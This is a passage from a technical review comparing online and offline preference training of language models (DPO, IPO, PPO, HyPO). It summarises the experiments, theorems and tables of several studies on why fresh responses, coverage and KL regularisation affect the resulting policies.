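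## The same loss on stored and on fresh responses

Contrastive losses such as DPO and IPO accept preference pairs from any source, so an experimenter can keep the loss fixed and change only where the responses come from. This removes much of the ambiguity in comparisons between DPO and PPO. In 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. They found that fresh responses produced better policies than stored ones, then tested five possible explanations for the difference.

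### Online and offline IPO on four datasets

The experiment used four public sets of human comparisons: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Tang and colleagues replaced the human judges with a gold model, as Gao and colleagues had done in their work on over-optimisation. The gold model was a preference model with 11 billion parameters, which they trained on the human labels and used to relabel all the stored pairs.

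The researchers trained the offline policy, which had 770 million parameters, directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they trained a proxy preference model of the same size on those pairs. The online policy then generated two responses to each prompt, the proxy picked the better one, and the policy was trained on the resulting labelled pairs. Both policies used the IPO loss and started from the same SFT model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on both responses from every pair in the four datasets.

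An online run in this set-up collects no new judgements from the gold model, and the proxy learned about the gold model's preferences only from the stored pairs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, online training has an obvious advantage because each new trial returns a true reward. Tang and colleagues point out that this advantage is absent here, so it was unclear beforehand whether online training would do better than offline training.

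The standard online run used 32 fresh pairs per step for 4,000 steps, or 128,000 pairs in total, with the regularisation weight $\beta$ set to 0.1. The researchers measured each checkpoint's KL divergence from the SFT model and its win rate against a fixed opponent on 2,048 training prompts. The opponent was a policy trained online with labels from the gold model itself, which also judged the comparisons.

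On all four datasets, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell, as expected from over-optimisation. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak was higher on every dataset. The difference between the peaks was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness.

Two features of the design favoured the offline policy. Tang and colleagues ran the offline method with three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths, and pooled the results, but they ran the online method with only one configuration. Earlier researchers had tuned that configuration extensively for summarisation, but nobody had tuned it for the other three datasets. The offline policy also learned from the gold model's own labels, whereas the online policy learned from a smaller model's imitation of them. The two policies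 therefore differed in labeller as well as in the source of responses, but the difference in labeller should have reduced the online policy's advantage.

### Coverage and the quality of responses

An online run produces responses from a policy that keeps changing, so it may cover more of the useful responses than a fixed dataset does. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair and its label from an online run and trained a new policy on them.

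Training on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because the new policy starts from the same point and makes the same updates. The researchers had to match the two data streams token by token to confirm this. Even one or two missing batches made the learning curves diverge drastically.

They then shuffled the pairs from the online run, keeping the same prompts, responses and labels but changing the order. A policy that had barely changed from the SFT model might now train on responses from the end of the online run, and a well-trained policy on responses from the start. If coverage explained the advantage of online training, shuffling should have done little harm. But the shuffled data gave little improvement over the original stored pairs, except on Chatbot Arena, where the policy came much closer to the online result.

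For IPO on the other datasets, then, training on the right responses at some point was not enough. A small amount of shuffling did little damage, so the responses did not need to come from the exact current policy. The shuffled dataset is an experimental tool rather than a practical alternative, because creating it requires a complete online run.

The shuffled data contain many poor responses from early in the online run, and these could undo progress if they appear late in training. Tang and colleagues therefore built another dataset, in which the final online policy generated both responses to every prompt and the gold model labelled them. The offline policy trained on this dataset improved only slightly over the SFT model, and its win rate stayed low at all KL divergences, although the policy that generated the data had a very high win rate.

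Tang and colleagues see this as a failure of the usual theory of offline training, which they take to predict that the trained policy will improve on the policy that generated the data. The derivation assumes that the data-generating policy gives some probability to every possible response. In practice, its samples cover only a small part of them, and the policy being trained starts out producing different responses. The pairs can show which of two excellent responses is better without showing the SFT model how to get from its own responses to either.

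### Ranking responses and writing them

A contrastive loss turns the policy into a classifier, since the difference between two log-ratios predicts which response is better. The proxy preference model is also a classifier. If it is more accurate than the policy, online training may perform better because it uses the proxy to compare responses.

Tang and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the gold model. On training data, the proxy preference models reached about 70% to 90%, depending on the dataset, while the offline policies reached 60% to 70%. The proxy models were also generally more accurate than either policy on responses from the online run, though their accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the stored data. The researchers suggest two reasons for the proxy models' advantage. A preference model takes both responses as input together, and it outputs a single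 number, while a policy has to express its ranking through the probabilities of two long texts.

The online policies classified the stored pairs with slightly below 50% accuracy, yet they wrote better responses than the offline policies. Among the offline checkpoints, accuracy on the stored pairs had little correlation with win rate. Improving an offline policy's accuracy on its training pairs is therefore unlikely to make its responses much better.

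This fits how each policy is trained. An offline policy sees the same pairs repeatedly and can learn to rank them by lowering the probability of both responses, as its falling likelihoods showed. An online policy has no fixed set of pairs to learn, because each slight improvement in ranking one batch changes the responses it generates for the next. The theoretical optimum under a Bradley–Terry gold model would rank every pair correctly. Even the online policies could not rank their own current responses significantly better than chance, so all the policies in the study were probably far from optimal.

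The correlation test still does not rule out a role for the judge. It relates a policy's own accuracy to its win rate, whereas an online policy learns from the proxy's rankings. If the proxy ranks new responses better than the offline policy does, that could partly explain why online training works. Ruling this out would require varying the proxy's accuracy while holding the responses fixed. The accuracy curves also come from single runs with the default settings, so they give little evidence of how much the relationship varies between runs.

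### A supervised loss on the same data

Tang and colleagues next replaced IPO with the supervised loss on winning responses described earlier, which they call best-of-2. If the gap came only from the odd behaviour of contrastive losses on stored data, this change should have removed it.

The online advantage persisted on two datasets but not on the third, Chatbot Arena, where offline best-of-2 did about as well as online best-of-2 and slightly better at high KL divergences. More surprisingly, when the researchers saved the data from an online best-of-2 run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them with the same loss, the new policy's curve closely matched the online one. With IPO, by contrast, shuffling had removed most of the online advantage.

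| Loss | Original stored pairs | Online pairs, shuffled | Online pairs, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | worse than online | worse than online, except on Chatbot Arena | best |
| Best-of-2 | worse than online, except on Chatbot Arena | about as good as online | about as good as shuffled |

The effect of sampling order therefore depends on the loss. Best-of-2 worked as long as the dataset contained the right responses, but IPO also required training the policy on each response at about the time the policy would have generated it.

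A plausible explanation is the negative gradient. A supervised update makes the winning response more likely whatever the policy currently writes, and after a full pass through the data the policy has learned from all the winners, so the order of the examples may matter little. A contrastive update also lowers the probability of the losing response. This makes a real fault less common if the policy has just written that response, but if the policy hardly ever writes it, the update removes almost nothing from the policy's output and can shift probability in unhelpful ways, as in the squeezing effect.

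Another explanation is that best-of-2 changes the policy less than IPO does. Responses from early and late in the run would then differ less, so shuffling them would matter less whatever the loss. Tang and colleagues claim a match only over the range of KL divergence that their best-of-2 runs reached. Shuffling IPO data from a run restricted to that range would separate the two explanations.

In either case, the benefits of fresh responses and of a contrastive loss depend on each other, so they cannot be added together. The effect of fresh responses measured with IPO may differ from their effect with a supervised loss.

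### Larger policies

Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, keeping the proxy preference model at 770 million. Larger policies reached higher peak win rates, at roughly the same KL divergence as the smaller ones. To compare sizes, the researchers took the 90th percentile of each method's win rates and divided it by the online result at the same size.

On two of three tasks, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data shrank considerably as the policy grew. The gap between online training and training on the original stored pairs also shrank, but more slowly. On the third task, Chatbot Arena, there was no clear pattern, and online and offline training performed similarly at 3 billion parameters.

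The paper presents this as evidence that larger models alone will not close the gap. That holds for the sizes tested, but the gap shrank as models grew, and three sizes are too few to tell whether this trend would level off. The larger runs also used smaller batches and fewer training steps, and the 11-billion-parameter model saw only about half of the SFT data, while the smallest model went through the data three or four times. If coverage matters more and timing less as models grow, the result of the original shuffling test may apply mainly to small models.

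### Which stored pairs worked best

Tang and colleagues also tested which kinds of stored pairs were best for offline IPO. They varied how close the responses were to what the SFT model would write, how much the two responses in a pair differed, and how good the responses were. They generated new pairs with the SFT model and with the online policy after 800 and 4,000 steps, and the gold model labelled every pair.

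| Who wrote the two responses | Close to the SFT model | Contrast within the pair | Quality | Result of offline IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset (similar to SFT model and SFT model) | both responses | small | lowest | among the best |
| SFT model and 800-step policy | one response | large | medium | among the best |
| 800-step and 4,000-step policies | neither | large | high | poor |
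| 4,000-step policy, both responses | neither | small | highest | poor |

The original pairs count as close to the SFT model because that model was trained on both responses in each pair. The two datasets with at least one response close to the SFT model gave the best results, and which was better depended on the task. Neither contrast nor quality helped when both responses were far from the SFT model.

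The researchers conclude that making the data more on-policy is the most reliable way to improve offline training. Pairs close to the SFT model resemble the first batches of an online run, so the policy can take one good step before the stored data begin to go out of date.

The ablation cannot separate the effect of response quality from the effect of distance from the SFT model, because the better responses came from policies that had moved further from it. The results show that higher quality did not compensate for greater distance in these runs, but not how much quality matters when the distance stays the same. A set of good responses that the SFT model could plausibly have written, such as the best of many samples from it, would have separated the two effects.

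Throughout the study, the gold model both labelled the data and judged the results, so a policy could score higher by exploiting that model's quirks, although this applies to online and offline policies alike. The models were small even for 2024, and responses were limited to 128 tokens. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger pretrained models might change some of their conclusions. They compared policies at equal KL divergence, not equal compute, so the results do not show which method a developer with a fixed budget should choose.

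### Varying how fresh the responses are

In their first experiments, Tajwar and colleagues trained each policy on responses it had generated itself and varied how old those responses were when the policy learned from them.

The researchers varied how many responses the policy generated at a time but kept the minibatch size fixed, so extra data per update cannot explain a difference between runs. In the PPO runs on the Min Length task, which rewards shorter responses, each update used 64 responses. A policy that generates 64 at a time is always on-policy. One that generates 256 makes four updates before sampling again, and the fourth uses responses generated three updates earlier.

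Even with this modest delay, policies that sampled more often learned to write shorter responses in fewer updates, although the reward came from an imperfect learned model. Reward-weighted regression and REINFORCE showed the same general pattern, apart from some unstable runs. In the Skew Length task, where the stored preference data differ sharply from what the reference model writes, delay produced larger gaps in the learned reward than in Min Length.

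In the Mode Length task, where the best response has the dataset's average length of 203 words, sampling more often made almost no difference, and some of the most on-policy runs were less stable. The earlier toy problem, whose reward is known exactly, gave a similar result. Best-of-N learned faster when it sampled in small, frequent batches, but stale responses did much less harm when the reward peaked among responses that the reference policy already favoured.

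The pattern also held for the Pythia model on AlpacaFarm. Both REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression reached a lower gold reward when the policy sampled less often.

These results suggest that fresh responses help when the policy has to move far from the reference model to find good responses. Its old samples then quickly become unrepresentative, while new ones show what its latest changes have produced. Old samples remain representative if the good responses are near the starting point. However, most of the evidence comes from tasks that the researchers designed to have a near or distant reward peak. A developer with ordinary preference data would have to infer where the peak is.

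### Fresh responses with a contrastive loss

Tajwar and colleagues then combined fresh responses with a contrastive loss. For each prompt, the current policy generated several responses, a reward model ranked them, and the researchers paired a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. They trained the policy on these pairs with DPO or IPO.

In the toy problem, this on-policy version of IPO learned faster and reached a higher reward than offline IPO. It also beat on-policy reward-weighted regression, which uses fresh samples but has no negative gradient. Both results held whether the reward peak was near or distant.

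On-policy DPO gave the best results in the length tasks with a distant reward peak, Min Length and Skew Length, where it learned faster and ended with shorter responses than offline DPO, PPO and the on-policy supervised methods. On Mode Length, all the methods performed similarly. Tajwar and colleagues also found that on-policy DPO's running time compared well with PPO's.

On-policy DPO did better than both offline DPO, which applies the same loss to stored responses, and on-policy reward-weighted regression, which uses fresh responses but has no negative gradient. Fresh responses and the negative gradient therefore each helped even when the other was already present. Tajwar and colleagues describe them as complementary. Sampling determines which responses the policy can learn about, and the contrastive loss gives a stronger signal from each batch.

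PPO also has both ingredients, but on-policy DPO still beat it on the two tasks with distant peaks. The two methods differ in their loss and in other parts of the algorithm, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of freshness. Tajwar and colleagues caution that on-policy DPO would not always beat PPO. A reward based only on length is also unusually easy for a reward model to learn, and when the reward model has larger errors, training with a stronger learning signal may exploit them faster.

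### Replications on newer models

The clearest replication of the online advantage comes from the 2025 experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, described earlier. Their online and offline DPO runs differed only in how often the researchers updated the copy of the model that generated responses. In the offline runs, they never updated it, so every response came from the starting model.

The offline pairs were on-policy when training began, and the same reward model or answer checker labelled both the offline and the online pairs. This makes the comparison stricter than one between fresh responses and somebody else's dataset. The difference between the runs therefore reflects the responses becoming outdated as the policy changed. On AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 as the judge, offline DPO achieved a little under half of online DPO's gain over the starting model.

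On mathematics, a program checked the answers, so errors in a learned reward model could not affect the labels.

| Training | Math500 (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AMC23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |

Online DPO gained 11.3 points on Math500, compared with 6.3 for offline DPO. On NuminaMath, the gains were 5.7 and 2.5 points. The differences on AMC23 are too small to interpret because the standard errors are five to seven points. Unlike Tang and colleagues, Lanchantin and colleagues compared selected checkpoints without matching their KL divergence. For instruction following, they chose the checkpoint with the highest reward-model score on held-out prompts, so part of the difference could come from online training moving the policy further.

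Fresh responses do not always give better results, however. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO in two rounds. In each round, the pairs contained either stored responses from UltraFeedback or responses the model had generated. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. For Zephyr, the second-round results of runs that began with fresh responses are calculated from the gains and ratios in the paper.

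| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct (%) | Zephyr 7B SFT (%) | Phi-2 2.7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| stored | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| fresh | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| stored | stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| stored | fresh | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| fresh | stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| fresh | fresh | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

For Llama 3, fresh responses were better in both rounds. For Zephyr, stored responses were better in the first round by 7 points. After that round of training on stored responses, a second round on fresh ones added 12.5 points, while a second round on stored ones added only 3. Two rounds of fresh responses left Zephyr about 14 points behind the model that had started with stored ones. For Phi-2, stored responses were always ahead, by at most 1.8 points, but the model won only around 5% of comparisons, which makes it a poor test of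 either method.

Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. Early on, a model benefits from diverse responses, including ones it would not produce itself, and later it benefits more from its own high-quality responses. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already gone through preference training, while the Zephyr model had only gone through SFT. Weak models may generate few responses worth learning from, so training them to prefer one of their own responses over another may help little.

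This fits poorly with the finding of Tang and colleagues that better responses from a distant policy barely helped. Differences in the data may explain the conflict. UltraFeedback pairs come from many models of varying ability, including some much stronger than Zephyr's SFT version, while the pairs that Tang and colleagues generated came from one policy at different points in a single training run. That policy was also trained to optimise a proxy, so its responses may have changed in ways that the SFT model could not easily learn. Neither study tested these explanations. At least in the first round, the Zephyr result contradicts any general rule that fresh responses are better.

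### Changing the generator in CROCO

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) ran a narrower test that kept the training offline and changed which model generated the stored pairs. They trained multilingual models on their own responses. For each of about 20,000 prompts in each of seven languages, a model wrote 64 responses and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the response scoring closest to two standard deviations below the prompt's average became the rejected one.

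The model writes all of these pairs before training, so they are on-policy only at the start. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes this approach as a compromise that avoids calling a judge throughout training.

In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B either on its own responses or on responses from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model. The prompts, reward model, selection rule and DPO loss were the same in both cases. The table shows how the average score on EuroEval, a set of language-understanding and knowledge tests, changed after joint training on all seven languages.

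| Language | Pairs from EuroLLM-9B | Pairs from aya-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |

The model's own responses worked better in five of the seven languages, by 0.6 or 0.7 points, and aya-3B's worked better in Danish and Italian. Averaged over the languages, the gain was 0.4 points with the model's own responses and 0.2 with aya-3B's. That 0.2-point difference is weak support for Zhang and colleagues' description of the contrast as sharp.

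They also conclude that the origin of the responses matters, rather than their quality. The experiment cannot establish this, because aya-3B is a weaker model and its responses received lower reward scores in every language. A better test would be to train EuroLLM-9B on responses from another model at least as capable. Training aya-3B on EuroLLM-9B's responses would help too, since the unfamiliar responses would then be the better ones.

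Response quality can matter a great deal, as a supervised comparison in the same paper shows. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned EuroLLM-9B on only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Training on its own responses barely changed the model's average score across the seven languages, while training on aya-3B's responses lowered scores in every language, by 6.8 points on average. Swapping the generator hurt the model far more under supervised training than under DPO.

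In the shuffling experiment, by contrast, the supervised loss was less sensitive than DPO. Shuffling changed only the order of the responses. Here, a weaker model wrote all the responses, and supervised training teaches the policy to copy them. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, which can still be informative when both are mediocre. The two losses are sensitive to different faults in the data, so a general ranking of losses by how well they tolerate off-policy data would be misleading.

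Zhang and colleagues also compared offline DPO with online DPO, using EuroLLM-9B on the Danish tests. Offline training raised the score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps, and the gain lasted. With online training, the score stayed within 0.2 points of its starting value and fluctuated more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that online training amplifies the biases of the fixed reward model, which scores responses throughout training, whereas offline training uses the scores only once, to choose the pairs.

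That explanation is possible, but the experiment is too limited to establish it. It covers one language and one online method, and the online policy generated 16 responses per prompt instead of 64. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 responses scores about 2.3 standard deviations above the average and the best of 16 about 1.8, so the online run probably had weaker chosen responses. The researchers call the result suggestive.

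The choice of tests may also explain why this result differs from the large online advantage that Lanchantin and colleagues found. Their instruction-following benchmarks use a language model to judge open-ended responses, so they measure something close to what their reward model measures. Much of EuroEval tests knowledge and reading comprehension, which preference training changes little, whatever the source of the responses. Elsewhere in their paper, Zhang and colleagues used an open-ended benchmark, where offline DPO on self-generated pairs beat the starting model more clearly. A fairer replication would compare the online and offline versions on that benchmark, with the same number of responses per prompt.

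## Why fresh responses help without new human labels

In most comparisons of online and offline training, the online policy receives no new human judgements. A reward model labels its fresh responses, and that model learned from the same stored pairs as the offline policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this makes it puzzling that online training does better. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing a dataset cannot increase the information it holds about its source. Training a reward model on human labels can lose information about people's preferences, and sampling from the policy cannot add any.

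The inequality limits how much information is available, but not how well training uses it. Any explanation therefore has to identify what offline training does badly with the same information. It might fail to control the model's responses outside the dataset, or it might learn a worse reward from the same labels.

### The gap when the loss and the labels are the same

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same SFT model and learned from the same preference pairs. In the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked. The table gives the percentage of 600 test posts on which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human-written one, averaged over three seeds.

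| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

For the smaller model, a second pass over the stored pairs added 2.5 points, while a pass over pairs generated by the offline DPO model added 9.6. The extra online round also improved a score that combines fit to the preference data with KL divergence from the reference model, so the advantage was not specific to GPT-4o.

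The policy generated all its summaries before each online run began, to save compute. These runs were on-policy only at the start, so their advantage came from the source of the summaries and their rankings, not from generating new pairs during training. Pairing the best and worst of 25 summaries may also give a clearer contrast than the original human comparisons.

In theory, the gap should not exist if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions, training finds the best fit, and the policy can represent the resulting optimum. RLHF turns a best-fitting reward $\hat r$ into a policy $\hat\pi$, which is the reference model reweighted by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, as in the derivation of DPO. The implicit reward of this policy is $\hat r$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels within each pair, so the implicit reward fits the labels as well as $\hat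 r$ does, and $\hat\pi$ also minimises the DPO loss. Conversely, the implicit reward of any DPO minimiser is a best-fitting reward, and RLHF on that reward returns the same policy. Swamy and colleagues proved this equivalence for any set of stored responses.

The equivalence is between two sets of solutions. If the preference pairs contain no information about some responses, many policies fit the pairs equally well, and two training procedures can produce different ones.

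### The three-response counterexample

Xu and colleagues, whose experiments on dialogue and programming favoured PPO, proved a theorem that seems to contradict this equivalence. Every policy that PPO can produce from a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but PPO cannot produce every policy that minimises that loss. The second claim rests on an example with three possible responses and a single stored pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$.

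| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One minimiser of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$. It reaches its minimum whenever $b=0$ and $a$ is positive, however small $a$ is. A policy can therefore minimise the loss while giving 90% of its probability to a response that nobody has judged. PPO cannot produce this policy, because the RLHF optimum multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, so a response with zero reference probability stays at zero.

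The proof depends on $y_3$ having a reference probability of zero, but a language model's softmax gives every sequence some probability. Suppose the reference probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. A reward model can fit the stored pair well and still score $y_3$ above $y_1$ by 0.54. With $\beta=0.1$, RLHF on this reward model makes $y_3$ nine times as likely as $y_1$, which is the same bad outcome. If the reference probability of $y_3$ were $10^{-50}$, the reward model would have to overrate it by 11.7 to have this effect. How well RLHF protects against this outcome therefore depends on how large the reward model's errors can be.

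Xu and colleagues also tested small neural networks on eight prompts and eight responses, where the unseen responses had non-zero reference probabilities. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated unseen responses too, but PPO still gave them low probability, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its explicit KL penalty. DPO can therefore favour unseen responses even where the theorem does not apply, though a test this small gives little evidence of how often this happens in language models.

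### Coverage and the KL divergence

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, made the idea of protection by degree precise. They assume that the reference model writes the stored responses. Global coverage then means that a single constant limits how far any policy can raise the probability of any response:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}\quad\text{for all }\pi,\,x,\,y$$

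A policy can put all its probability on one response, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must be at least 1 divided by the smallest probability the reference model gives any response. For responses of 100 tokens and the vocabulary in the earlier example, this minimum is at least $10^{500}$. Partial coverage requires a limit, $C_\varepsilon$, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\varepsilon$.

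Let $J$ be the true reward minus the KL penalty, and let $e$ be the mean squared error of the learned or implicit reward on responses from the reference model. Song and colleagues proved that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{e}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})=O\big(C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{e}\big)$$

RLHF gets the smaller constant because its policy has to stay near the reference model. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. The reference policy has a KL divergence of zero and an average score of at least $-R$. The RLHF policy must do at least as well on the training objective, and its average score is at most $R$, so its KL divergence cannot exceed $2R/\beta$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 20.

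DPO has no such limit, because its loss constrains the policy only on stored responses. Suppose the reference model produces only $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a DPO policy's implicit reward is too low by 0.01 for both. With $\beta=0.1$, each response has $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5%, of the probability it should have. The remaining 9.5% goes to $y_3$. The implicit reward is almost perfect on the stored responses, but the KL divergence is infinite because the reference model never produces $y_3$, so $J$ is minus infinity.

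This result also relies on $y_3$ having a reference probability of zero. If that probability were $10^{-50}$, $y_3$ would add about 10.7 to the KL divergence, for a penalty of about 1.07, which is still large compared with an error of 0.01.

The theory shows that bad DPO policies exist, but not that training finds them. It also assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded, but not the implicit reward. Song and colleagues justify this by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, but acknowledge that an unbounded reward model could make RLHF fail in the same way. Even with a bounded KL divergence, $C_\varepsilon$ can be enormous. If a policy gives a response 1% probability, a KL divergence of 5 allows that probability to be as much as $e^{500}$ times the reference model's.

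Generalisation between responses can make up for missing coverage. In an example from the same paper, the features of $y_2$ are halfway between those of $y_1$ and $y_3$, and the reference model gives all three responses equal probability. If the data contain only a preference for $y_2$ over $y_1$, DPO moves the policy in the direction from $y_1$ to $y_2$, which also leads to $y_3$. After a large enough step, the probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are about 9%, 24% and 67%. This improves the policy if $y_3$ is the best response, even though both responses in the data become less likely, but it does harm if $y_3$ is bad.

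### Fresh responses without labels

If the main problem is an uncontrolled KL divergence, fresh responses should help even when nobody labels them. Song and colleagues tested this with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on stored pairs and samples new responses from the current policy, which it uses only to estimate and penalise the KL divergence from the reference model. It needs no separate reward model.

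| Model | Method | Win rate on summaries (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

HyPO improved the win rate while keeping the policy closer to the reference model. The standard deviation across three seeds was about 2.5 points for both methods at 1.4B, so the 4.3-point gain there is less certain than the 6.1-point gain at 2.8B.

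To test general chat, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. HyPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the starting model. On MT-Bench, HyPO's benefit was mostly in avoiding the decline seen with DPO, which reduced the starting model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO scored 8.09.

Song and colleagues note that HyPO's win rates on summaries remain below those published for PPO. Controlling the KL divergence therefore seems to account for part of PPO's advantage, with the rest coming from labels on fresh responses or from other features of PPO.

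Swamy and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that regularisation explains the whole gap. SimPO does well on several benchmarks without any explicit penalty for leaving the reference model, and online training also outperforms offline training on some tasks where staying close to that model has little value. They also note that their own online and offline runs used the same regulariser. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because DPO's regularisation acts on the responses in its training pairs, so the same formula controls the policy's behaviour better when the policy generated those responses.

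### Stronger regularisation for stored pairs

Another reply to the coverage argument is that offline training needs a better penalty, not fresh responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting. Its method, $\chi^2$-Preference Optimization, changes one line of DPO to regularise with the $\chi^2$-divergence. Up to a constant, this divergence is the average of the probability ratio $\rho=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's own responses, or equivalently the average of $\rho^2$ over the reference model's. KL is the average of $\log\rho$ over the policy's responses, so it penalises very large ratios much less.

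Repeating the derivation of DPO shows why one line is enough. If the objective penalises $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\rho^2]$ as well as the KL divergence, both with weight $\beta$, the reward of a response under the best policy becomes

$$r(x,y)=\beta\big(\log\rho+\rho\big)+\text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

The extra term limits how much an error in the reward can distort the policy. Suppose the training signal overrates a response by 1, relative to a response whose probability has not changed. With $\beta=0.1$ and a KL penalty alone, the best policy makes the overrated response $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was. With the extra term, it becomes only about nine times as likely.

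Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires only single-policy concentrability, meaning the stored data must cover the target policy but not every possible policy. Their method is pessimistic, so it avoids responses whose value is uncertain given the data. Song and colleagues had noted that an earlier pessimistic method offered a similar guarantee but required too much computation for language models. They also conjectured that ordinary RLHF could not match this guarantee, because a policy with a small KL divergence can still have exponentially large probability ratios.

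In theory, then, a purely offline loss can be robust to over-optimisation. But pessimism cannot reveal good responses outside the data, and it makes the policy less likely to produce them. If poor regularisation were the whole cause of the online advantage, $\chi^2$-Preference Optimization on stored pairs should match online DPO with a reward model trained on those pairs. A guarantee against over-optimisation does not prove that the two methods match.

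Even when the reward has no error, the reference model can make the best policy favour the rejected response. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the best policy's log-odds for the chosen response over the rejected one equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 30 in log-odds, and the reward difference is 0.2 with $\beta=0.1$, the best policy still favours it by 28. They conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives in such cases, and propose adding constraints that make the policy favour the chosen response.

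Yang and colleagues' formula does not quite support the first conclusion. With enough labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the DPO loss is lowest at those same log-odds, so both methods would share the unwanted preference. They have identified when this shared optimum disagrees with human judgement, which is a useful warning about weak reference models, but it does not explain the advantage of online training in runs that share a reference model.

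### Judging a response and writing one

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response is simpler than writing one. In their maze example, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to produce the right turn at every point.

The same difference exists in text. For a policy trained with an entropy bonus and $\beta=1$, the logit of token $a$ after text $s$ is, up to a constant,

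$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ beginning with }s,a}e^{r(y)}$$

The sum runs over every way the response could continue. A policy's probabilities for the first word must already reflect the rewards of all the endings each word allows, while a reward model scores the finished response. Either one determines the other. Turning these logits into a policy is easy, but computing them from a reward requires solving the reinforcement learning problem.

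The hypothesis also assumes that neural networks need less data to learn simple functions than complex ones. If judging responses is simpler than writing them, training a reward model on the pairs will tend to find a simple reward, and reinforcement learning will then find a policy that is optimal for it. Together, the two stages search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas offline DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the labels equally well but correspond to complicated rewards. Swamy and colleagues proved that an offline method restricted to the smaller set would give the same result as RLHF, provided that the policy can represent the required optima.

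This account is compatible with the data processing inequality because the reward model's bias towards simple rewards is an assumption about the task, not extra information from the labels.

Swamy and colleagues found some evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They used reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to choose the best of several summaries. Larger policies improved the results, but larger reward models made almost no difference.

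They then looked for tasks where the online advantage should disappear. One task was to summarise each post in two words, which cut the maximum length from 53 tokens to 5 and made the summaries much easier to write. The win rate was 21.9% after offline DPO, and an online round raised it only to 23.2%.

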